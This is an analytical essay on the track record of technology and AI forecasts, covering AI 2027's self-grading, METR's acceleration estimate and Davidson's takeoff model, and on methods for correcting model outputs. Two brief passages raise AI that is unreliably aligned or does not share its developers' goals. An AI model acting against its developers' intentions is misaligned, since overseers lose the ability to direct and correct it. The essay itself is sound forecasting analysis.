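It is easy to collect failed forecasts that support either view. A fairer sample includes only cases in which forecasters published numbers in advance, someone later checked them, and a credible account explains what went wrong. Nuclear plants, first-of-a-kind process plants, solar power and the trade effects of NAFTA (the 1994 agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico) all meet these conditions. Driverless cars meet them only loosely, because the best-known forecasts are individual companies' targets,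 but they are the most similar of the five to AI.

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Main source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer process plants | Cost estimates from the research stage | About twice as expensive | Unproven technology and poorly defined projects |
| American nuclear plants begun in 1966–77 | Utilities' cost estimates | About three times as expensive | New safety rules and design changes during construction |
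| Driverless cars | Up to a million Waymo trips a day in the early 2020s | About 36,000 a day in spring 2025 | Rare situations on the road, and slow expansion from city to city |
| Solar power, 2010–20 | Costs fall 2.6 percent a year | Costs fell 15 percent a year | Assumed limits on growth and minimum costs |
| Canadian exports relative to GDP, 1988–99 | Up about 4 percent | Up about 53 percent | New products and changes in productivity |

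Edward Merrow, Kenneth Phillips and Christopher Myers studied 44 process plants, which make products such as chemicals and fuels, for RAND's *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981). The plants produced less than planned. In the study's statistical model, each commercially unproven step lowered a plant's output in the second half of its first year by nearly 10 percentage points of design capacity, and handling solids lowered it by about 18 points. Planners already knew most of the factors that explained the forecasting errors, including how much of the equipment was new.

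Cost estimates for nuclear plants did not improve with experience. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) gives costs, excluding interest, for 75 plants. Those begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about 109 percent more than their owners had estimated, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about 281 percent more.

Companies missed their target dates for driverless cars by years. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless ride service by 2021, but in 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company developing the technology. Waymo's figure of a million trips a day was what the 20,000 cars it planned to order could potentially provide, so it was partly advertising. Companies that want investors and customers have a reason to announce early dates, and that incentive, rather than overlooked frictions, may explain some of the error.

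Solar forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections from the large energy and climate models that inform government policy. None had solar costs falling by more than 6 percent a year. The average projection would have made solar power 23 percent cheaper over ten years, but it became about 80 percent cheaper.

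Many of these models included a minimum cost for solar power and a limit on how quickly it could expand, and these frictions were far too strong. Solar panels get cheaper as factories make more of them, so a limit on expansion also keeps the modelled price high, which reduces sales.

The economist Timothy Kehoe checked three prominent models of NAFTA in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models of the Impact of NAFTA* (2003). The models compared the economy before and after the agreement and skipped the adjustment in between, so they left out frictions much as takeoff models do. They still greatly underestimated the growth of trade. Kehoe found large increases in trade in products that the countries had barely traded before, but in the models trade grew mainly where it already existed.

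Some of the gap comes from events the models weren't meant to cover. They predicted the effect of NAFTA alone, but the recorded growth also includes the effects of other events, such as Canada's 1989 trade agreement with the United States. Comparing a conditional forecast with the full outcome makes the forecast look worse than it was, and the same would be true of a takeoff model if governments paused AI development.

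### What panels expected of AI

AI forecasts are easier to score because many people have forecast the same questions. In December 2024 the AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, began asking people what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
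|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
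| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. That does not fully explain their low revenue forecasts, because many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only about $19 billion.

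These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI's progress. Most were AI Digest newsletter readers or followers on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, graded her own forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she calls the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

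Broader panels forecast benchmark results less accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored the panel's forecasts alongside his own. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and joined the panel in August 2025.

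Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most panellists expected AI to be able to complete three-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

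The Forecasting Research Institute similarly says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as small, though it is a doubling, just like a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Both mistakes were about the trend itself, not about frictions.

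In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet fully verified it, but if it is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

But the panels were right about the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees there have been none. He considers the leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

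### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the coming years in enough detail to be checked. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 predictions for 2025. It scored each prediction by how fast progress had been relative to the scenario, so a measure that took 16 months to rise as far as the scenario had it rise in 12 would score 75 percent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's.

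The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score rose only from 72 to 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at 104 percent of the pace implied by the scenario's original model, but at only 66 percent of the pace shown on its published graph, which contained an error.

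The result also depends on which average is used. The mean over all 15 predictions is 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The authors rejected both figures because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they consider a less useful measure of progress.

At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a one-year takeoff would take about a year and a half. Adjusting for expected slowdowns in computing power and hiring moved the estimate for the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

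The shortfall overstates how wrong their beliefs were. They have since explained that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely and that their median dates were somewhat later, so they should have expected real progress to be slower than in the scenario more often than not.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace of progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's. Part of the rise may come from a change of questions, because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They also acknowledged errors in the scenario, including its prediction that China would merge its AI projects.

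In November, METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. This report changed the view of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) more than anything before it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario.

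This reverses one of the August grades. The August grading also compared how much AI speeds up AI research with the scenario, and that measure was much further behind than most of the others, partly because the estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start had been lowered. If METR is right, the later part of the scenario could arrive on time even though the earlier part was slow.

The November estimate depends on evidence that outsiders cannot check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data. One person who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming objected that the report "is missing too much". At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2.

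Other fast forecasts are also hard to grade fairly, because the result depends on when they are graded. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays predicting rapid progress. It marks revenue as behind his sketch of about $100 billion a year, since the most generous figure from March 2026 was about $60 billion. If he meant the leading companies' combined revenue, they reached that level by July.

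### Benchmarks and real work

A forecast can predict benchmark results accurately but still be wrong about the real-world performance they are meant to measure. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete with records of how staff at AI companies use their companies' systems. At an 80 percent success rate, AI completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too long.

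If task lengths double every four months, a 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of progress. But Naam finds the gap is growing, so on his evidence the delay would be longer.

The two measures are not directly comparable. METR counts how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who knows the work could be up to ten times as fast. That alone might reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam's figure for OpenAI also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. *AI 2027* had acknowledged that real work could differ from benchmarks.

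Even so, his evidence is relevant to Davidson's 20 percent milestone. High scores on well-specified tests do not show that AI can do the corresponding work in a company, even after a year of adjustments. METR's November estimate has the same weakness because it measures progress mainly by scores on such tests.

### Has anyone tested a takeoff model on the past?

The reviewer of Davidson's draft proposed testing the Full Takeoff Model by starting it in 2012, but nobody appears to have published that test. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer also suggested weighting tasks by their economic value in 2000 or 2010 instead of 2020, to see whether the choice of year changes the results.

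The inputs can be checked separately, and one of Davidson's turned out to be far too low. Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared Davidson's inputs, and those of an earlier forecast by Cotra, with what happened. A reader quotes his comparison under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Both forecasters were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but they assumed that algorithms improve by about 30 percent a year. Alexander puts the real figure at about 200 percent, which means efficiency triples each year.

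He traces Cotra's error largely to one paper, which measured progress on AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Progress on that task was slow because researchers had already found the easy gains, but tasks at the frontier of AI had more room for improvement. Estimates of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the task.

In Davidson's eight-year toy calculation, software adds about 0.12 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Tripling software efficiency every year adds 0.48. If that rate lasted and nothing else changed, the calculation would give about four years instead of eight, even without AI doing any of the research. This input alone would then make the forecast too slow by more than the 30 percent that Davidson added for missing frictions.

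The AI Futures Project has come closest to testing a model of the feedback loop itself. Its AI Futures Model calculates how much AI speeds up research at each level of capability. In August 2026, even with its authors' most aggressive inputs, the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. If METR's estimate is right, the model's forecast was too slow.

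The same August update added a friction, the time it takes to retrain systems with new algorithms, which made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower. This correction may still be right, because training time matters most once AI does nearly all the research, and a model can be too slow in one phase and too fast in the next.

After the METR report, the authors kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate. Their median date for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers became February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance of reaching that milestone before 2029. The forecast was never precise, since one report with redacted evidence could move it this far. The authors also warned that they had written the November update quickly and might have made modelling errors.

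Curves fitted to past data are easier to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several shapes, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data it had not used. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Energy researchers test their methods in the same way. Way and colleagues, for example, used forecasting methods that had been checked against the cost histories of more than 50 technologies.

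Even if Davidson's model, started from 2012, correctly predicted the years to 2022, that would tell us little about takeoff, because AI did almost none of the research on AI in that period and the feedback loop would barely have operated. The run would test Davidson's assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, which Alexander's comparison already does in part.

None of these tests covers takeoff duration, because nobody has yet observed a takeoff from start to finish. Forecasters can only grade the levels reached along the way and the dates of early milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Stating that assumption is clearer than leaving it out, but the condition makes the forecasts harder to score if governments or companies slow development.

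### Unit costs, adoption and large projects

One possible explanation for this record is that forecasters underestimate how fast capabilities improve and unit costs fall, but overestimate how fast technologies are adopted and projects are completed. Solar costs and AI benchmark scores fit the first part. Driverless cars and the two kinds of plant fit the second, as does electrification, which took decades to raise factory productivity.

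AI revenue does not fit this pattern, because it depends on people adopting the technology and still grew about twice as fast as the AI Digest's forecasters expected. Most members of the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. Trade after NAFTA, which depended on firms changing what they bought and sold, also grew faster than the models predicted.

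How an idealised forecast turns out seems to depend more on what the product requires of its makers and users than on whether the forecast is about capability or adoption. Manufacturers make solar panels in huge numbers and learn from each batch, while utilities built nuclear plants one at a time on different sites. People can use an AI subscription on devices they already own, but a hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients has to change its procedures and accept legal risks, and its staff have to trust the results.

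Takeoff models contain both kinds of forecast. Growth in effective compute comes from mass-produced chips and from algorithms that companies can copy at no cost, so the solar forecasts are a reasonable warning against assuming limits too early. Growth in world output, which GATE forecasts at 23 percent in 2027, also requires new factories, robots and reorganised firms, so forecasts of it are closer to those for nuclear plants.

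Davidson's end milestone is harder to classify because, although it is a capability, AI reaches it only when it can do every cognitive task. Driverless cars could handle ordinary roads years before companies let them carry passengers without a safety driver, because engineers still had to deal with rare situations. If the last tasks in the economy are as varied as those situations, a capability forecast could predict too slow a start to takeoff and too fast a finish.

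These cases are also a selected sample. People remember spectacular errors, and researchers are more likely to check a forecast that failed badly than one that came out roughly right. The AI Digest forecasters' nearly exact median for FrontierMath is less memorable than the nuclear overruns, but it is as much a part of the record. The errors in the 2,905 solar projections are not independent, because far fewer research teams produced them, often with similar assumptions.

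Also, no past technology did its own research. Cheaper solar panels led to more production, which made panels cheaper, but people still did the research. Past forecasts can test parts of Davidson's 12-year estimate for a takeoff in which people do all the work, such as how quickly chips get cheaper. They are much less useful for testing his estimate that automation shortens the takeoff by seven years, and the evidence from inside AI companies is recent and partly secret.

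## Methods for correcting a model's output

Past technology forecasts erred in both directions, so no single multiplier will turn a takeoff model's output into a good prediction. A forecaster can adjust the output by judgement, build the missing frictions into the model, compare the output with similar past cases, average it with other forecasts, or refit the model to new data.

### Adjusting by judgement

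Davidson used his judgement to lengthen his simulated takeoffs by about 30 percent and add about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff in under a year. Open Philanthropy published the simulated percentiles alongside his personal ones, so anyone can repeat the two adjustments and see how much of his final view they explain.

Lengthening every simulated takeoff by 30 percent moves the median from 2.9 years to 3.8. If there is also a 10 percent chance that a sudden jump in AI's abilities makes takeoff shorter than a year, and a 90 percent chance that the lengthened distribution applies, the median falls to about 3.2 years. This is the 44th percentile of the lengthened distribution, because 10 of the 50 percentage points below the new median come from the jump and the other 40 come from the lengthened distribution's 90.

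The table does the same for other percentiles. It assumes that jumps are equally likely to take any time up to a year, and it estimates values between the published percentiles.

| Percentile | Economy, simulated | Economy, rebuilt | Economy, Davidson's view | Research, rebuilt | Research, Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
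| 50 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 7.6 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 90 | 12.5 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 25 |

The two steps reproduce his figures for software and hardware research almost exactly up to the 80th percentile, but not his longest takeoffs. To get 20 years for the economy, he would have to lengthen the slow runs by about 70 percent instead of 30. He gives no separate reason for the larger increase. It may partly reflect the runs in which AI has not automated everything by 2100, which the simulated percentiles leave out.

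The 30 percent lengthening adds 0.9 years at the median and the jump takes away 0.6, so his median barely moves. But the jump matters far more than the lengthening in the fastest tenth of cases, and the lengthening matters far more in the slowest tenth. The chance of a takeoff lasting either under one year or over ten therefore rises from roughly 29 percent to 44 percent.

The corrections would not cancel under other beliefs. A reader who rules out jumps would use 3.8 years, while one who keeps the jump but thinks frictions double every duration would get about 5 years.

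The main weakness of this method is that nobody can check it, because Davidson doesn't say how much each friction contributes to his 30 percent. He also described his probabilities as "massively in flux".

### Building frictions into the model

A modeller who adds a friction as a parameter specifies its size and where it acts, and the model then produces a whole new path. The whole path matters because frictions that look alike at the median can differ greatly elsewhere. The table applies three simple kinds of friction to Davidson's simulated takeoffs in the general economy.

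| Percentile | Model | Everything takes 30 percent longer | One extra year of waiting | Takeoff never lasts under six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 90 | 12.5 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 12.5 |

The first two corrections give almost the same median takeoff duration. But for the fastest takeoffs, which leave people the least time to react, one correction gives a duration three times as long as the other.

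In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added retraining time to its model, which mainly makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Simulating the training run also lets the project estimate the effect of a policy that reduces the computing power available for AI development, which it could not do with a general allowance of 30 percent. The project had overlooked retraining time until recently and says it may have missed other such delays.

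Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, used a quicker method and adjusted the takeoff lengths of finished simulations. He thought real research has more sequential steps than the model includes, so he gave each run a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum takeoff. To account for AI's help with designing and making chips, which the model omits, he also gave each run a maximum takeoff of two years, five years, ten years or none, with equal probability. An eight-year takeoff therefore has a 50 percent chance of staying at eight years and a 25 percent chance each of being cut to five or two.

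Halstead's numbers, like most friction parameters, are guesses, because few people have measured the delays. A modeller can also keep adding frictions until the result looks reasonable, which is why Epoch AI left its three add-ons out of the default version of GATE.

### Reference class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that planners concentrate on the details of their own case and neglect how similar cases turned out. Kahneman later called a forecast based on similar cases the outside view. He once joined a team to write a school textbook. Its members expected to finish in about two years, but they took eight. After they made their estimate, one of them recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

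Reference class forecasting predicts a case from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases instead of from its own plan. Kahneman and Tversky's correction was

corrected estimate = class average + k × (original estimate − class average)

where k, between 0 and 1, is how well estimates of this kind have predicted outcomes. If similar transitions had taken 20 years on average, a model gave 3 years and k was 0.5, the corrected estimate would be 11.5 years.

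Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, made this into a procedure for planners. They pick a class of similar projects, collect the distribution of outcomes, and place their own project in it. In his 2004 guidance for the British Department for Transport, he advised railway promoters to add 40 percent to their estimated cost if they accepted a 50 percent chance of overrunning the new budget, and 57 percent if they accepted only a 20 percent chance.

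The UK Treasury publishes uplifts for time as well as cost, based on a review of 50 large public projects. Its upper figures for duration are 4 percent for standard buildings, 25 percent for unusual civil engineering and 54 percent for equipment and software development. Appraisers start from the upper figure and reduce it as they deal with the risks behind it. Applying these uplifts to Davidson's 2.9 years would give 3.0, 3.6 and 4.5 years. His own 30 percent falls within the range.

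An uplift measures how far past projects overran their plans, but a takeoff model is not a plan to automate all cognitive work by a certain date. The errors in the model's inputs also have nothing to do with how public bodies buy buildings or software.

Choosing the reference class is harder, and the choice can determine the answer. In his case for a slow takeoff, Davidson considers how long AI took to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and checkers. The research group AI Impacts found that it took decades, which is a reason to doubt any model in which AI crosses that range for most valuable tasks in under ten years.

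He also says the games may mislead because researchers worked on them with older methods, funding grew more slowly, and AI did not help with the research. The range from a beginner to a champion is also much wider than the range among professional players. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* agrees about professional players but describes an error in the other direction. A single game doesn't show how much harder some tasks are for AI than others, and takeoff requires AI to do all of them.

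Forecasters would shorten the model's timeline if they used the solar projections as the reference class, and lengthen it if they used nuclear plants. I would not trust an uplift for a whole takeoff, but reference classes exist for some of its parts. Forecasters could use records of how long chip factories take to build, or how late companies finish training runs, to correct those inputs one by one.

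### Averaging several forecasts

Averaging combines two or more forecasts of the same milestones into one distribution, with a weight for each forecast. Suppose a reader gives three-quarters of the weight to Davidson's simulations and a quarter to the view, suggested by the games, that takeoff will certainly last more than ten years. The chance of a takeoff that long rises from about 14 percent to 35 percent, and the median length rises from 2.9 years to about 4.7.

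Averaging models' outputs works best when their errors differ. Neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes the intangible capital that firms have to build, so an average of the two would omit it as well. The models also produce different kinds of output. Davidson reports years between two levels of ability, Potlogea and Ho report growth rates at given levels of automation, and Acemoglu reports a productivity gain over ten years. Someone would have to convert these to the same milestones before averaging them, and each step would require new assumptions.

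The AI Futures Project averages versions of its own model that differ in how they estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding. They base the estimate on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, on how much AI speeds up software engineers, or on the revenue of the leading AI company. Each author chooses their own weights for the average.

All three versions gave similar dates in August, and Daniel Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the versions share the rest of the model, and the same people chose the parameters. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied faster progress than was likely in the model under any author's settings.

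Averaging can also add evidence from outside the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives some weight to a simple extrapolation of AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project points out that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

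Expert opinion is another outside source. In April, the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to company researchers who said that automated AI research was coming soon. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected automated AI research by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it. But experts who have read the models are not an independent check on them, and expert panels' forecasts of AI benchmarks for 2026 were mostly too low.

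### Refitting to new data

A modeller can also keep the equations and update the inputs. The April refit added newly tested systems and shortened the estimated doubling time of task length from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's version. In the same refit, he used his own judgement to cut the task length he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one, because one new system had impressed him. Eli Lifland's median date for automated coding moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

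By August the authors had refitted the model again, and each of them then adjusted its output by hand. The dates in the last column come from a chart by Lifland and colleagues.

| Author | Adjustment to the date of automated coding | Adjustment to takeoff after it | Personal 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for automated coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | One month sooner, slightly more confident | Faster | January 2027, November 2027, April 2030 |
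| Lifland | Later | Faster | June 2027, January 2030, October 2070 |
| Halstead | Less confident: 60 percent by January 2030 instead of 70 | A minimum and a maximum length on some runs | January 2027, January 2029, January 2050 |

Lifland moved his date later than the model's because the model might contain unknown mistakes and AI companies might run short of data. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he now thinks his own median, 2030, was more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model's authors have tested it more thoroughly. But he thinks takeoff after the milestone will be faster than the model predicts, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and its effects on the wider economy.

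The November refit kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's report. They got 1.7 by raising the overall pace, about 2, to the power 0.8, AI's share of the acceleration. In the remaining simulations, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers was February 2027.

When they also required AI to have been speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because the runs that met this requirement were accelerating more slowly. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. After weighing these results, they all forecast that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially.

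The filter has two weaknesses. First, METR's plausible range for the overall pace implies an AI contribution of 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold, so runs well away from 1.7 could also be right. Second, the filter can only choose among futures that the model already produces, so any error in the equations remains in the surviving runs. Those runs were also unusual, because a speed-up as large as 1.7-fold was rare in the model. Attempts to find the cause of the model's error reached no firm conclusion.

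Refits also depend on which data the forecaster includes. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimated pace at Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace when METR counted recent internal systems. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the November forecasts but worries that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Refitting to test scores also doesn't correct the gap between scores and real work that *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes.

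### Counting the same thing twice

All of these corrections can count a friction twice, for example by slowing GATE's chip progress to account for delays that its data already reflect. When the data already reflect a friction, only a change in its strength needs correcting. Suppose security reviews reduced research speed by 20 percent in the past and will reduce it by 30 percent in future. The correction is then to multiply the fitted rate by 0.7/0.8, which cuts it by 12.5 percent. Cutting it by 30 percent would count the effect of the past reviews twice.

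Halstead thinks AI systems' poor judgement and unreliable alignment with their developers' intentions might limit automated coding. These faults have already reduced how much AI speeds up engineers, so the measured trend includes their effect. He would correct for them only if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill and later become the bottleneck.

Milestone definitions can also include a friction. Davidson's "readily" already allows up to a year for workflow changes at both the 20 percent and the 100 percent milestones, so adding that year to the time between them would be a mistake.

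Modellers can also count the same speed-up twice. The AI Futures Project used to assume that the current pace of progress was what people would achieve without AI. Suppose an index of capability rises by 15 points a year and AI already speeds up progress 1.2-fold, so people alone would add 12.5 points. If modellers take 15 as the human rate and apply the speed-up again, they get 18, and their forecast dates are too early. The project corrected this in August.

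A correction can count the same evidence twice even when it counts no friction twice. Davidson redrew his other inputs whenever they implied that AI could already do too much, but he left the amount of computation needed for human-level AI as it was. He had taken that input from Cotra's earlier forecast, and she had already adjusted it for the fact that such AI did not seem close, so adjusting it again would have counted that evidence twice.

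### An order of steps

Readers can apply these steps to any published duration, and the order matters because new data may already include some of the frictions they want to add.

1. Write down the start and end milestones, and whether each is an ability of AI or an effect on the world. Find out whether the number comes from one run, from many simulations or from the author's personal view. A personal view may already include the frictions.
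2. Replace any outdated inputs and run the model again, if its authors have made it public.
3. List the missing frictions and accelerants. Cross out anything that the milestones' definitions cover, and anything that acted with the same strength while the data were being collected.
4. Apply each remaining factor in the form it would take: a percentage for slower work, a fixed time for a single wait, or a minimum for steps that nobody can shorten. Give sudden jumps their own share of the probability, as Davidson did.
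5. Compare the result with another forecast of the same milestones, or compare its parts with past cases. Move towards the comparison only as far as its record justifies.
6. Report a range along with the conditions that still apply, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown.

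## How headline durations are reported, cited and misread

Before correcting a takeoff duration, a reader needs the number the modeller published, its milestones and its conditions. Most people see the duration in a blog post, video or headline, which often omits some of these.

### Davidson's three years

The abstract of *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, gives the model's median prediction for the time between his 20 and 100 percent milestones as "just 3 years". Davidson mentions only in a footnote to the table of results that this prediction is conditional on AI reaching full automation by 2100.

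Scott Alexander summarised the work on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2023. Liu and Writer retold it in a script for the animated video channel Rational Animations. Davidson also discussed it in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), which has a chapter on the forecast.

| Where the three years appear | What goes from 20 to 100 percent | Ability or actual use | Range | 2100 condition |
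|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's abstract | Cognitive tasks | "could readily automate" | In a later table | In a footnote |
| Astral Codex Ten, opening | "all human jobs" | AI that "can do" them | None | None |
| Astral Codex Ten, near the end | "the economy" | Unclear | None | None |
| Liu and Writer | "human labor" | "automatable" | 10 months to 12 years | None |
| Future of Life Institute, chapter title | Not stated | Not stated | None | None |

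Describing Davidson's three-year takeoff in terms of jobs instead of tasks changes when it appears to start. An AI that can do a fifth of the tasks in every job can do 20 percent of tasks but no whole job. AI that can do 20 percent of jobs from start to finish would probably come later, when less than three years of the takeoff remained. Anyone who counted three years from that point would expect full automation too late.

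Without the word "cognitive", the forecast seems to include physical work. Davidson counts a plumber's thinking but not the pipe-fitting. Liu and Writer begin with "cognitive labor" and later shorten it to "human labor".

Alexander explains in a parenthesis that "can automate" means AI is smart enough in theory, though companies would still have to adapt it and supply the machinery. This is looser than Davidson's definition, which allows at most one year for those changes and requires enough chips. But Alexander later writes that takeoff "will go from 20% of the economy to 100%" in about three years, which seems to describe what AI actually does.

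In his forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects about three years between the two levels of ability, but about ten years for AI to go from actually doing 20 percent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 percent. The ten-year forecast applies only if AI shares its developers' goals. If it doesn't, he expects its effects to grow faster than its abilities.

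The 2100 condition makes less difference. Davidson's results imply that at least a tenth of the simulations miss that date. If exactly a tenth do, and all of those would have had long takeoffs, the median rises from 2.9 years to about 3.5.

Liu and Writer keep the range but subtract one median from another. They put full automation in 2043 and takeoff at three years, so they estimate that AI will be able to do 20 percent of labour by 2040. But the median start date doesn't generally equal the median end date minus the median takeoff length. Suppose three equally likely futures reach full automation in 2030, 2043 and 2060, after takeoffs of 3, 10 and 1 years. The median end date is 2043 and the median takeoff is 3 years, but the median start date is 2033, not 2040. In Davidson's simulations, later dates tend to go with longer takeoffs, so 2040 may still be close to the median start date.

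The podcast chapter title, "AI takeoff in 3 years", could mean that takeoff lasts three years or that it is three years away. Listeners hear the milestones in the previous chapter, but people who only skim the chapter list don't.

Even a reader who looks for the original number can find two. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years and states the 2100 condition in the same sentence.

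Readers can't turn the three-year estimate into a date without knowing whether AI has passed the 20 percent milestone. In *Is there a public tracker depicting at what dates AI has*, a forum user asked whether anyone had estimated how far AI had got on Davidson's measure. In 2023 Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, judging by estimates of the size of the AI market. Alexander wrote the same year that he couldn't rule out that AI could already do 20 percent of jobs.

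### GATE's 23 percent

Benzell and Fradkin began the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* by treating GATE's figure of 23 percent growth in 2027 as a prediction and calling it very unlikely. Within minutes, both hosts were misquoting the figure as 27 percent, perhaps because they confused it with the year.

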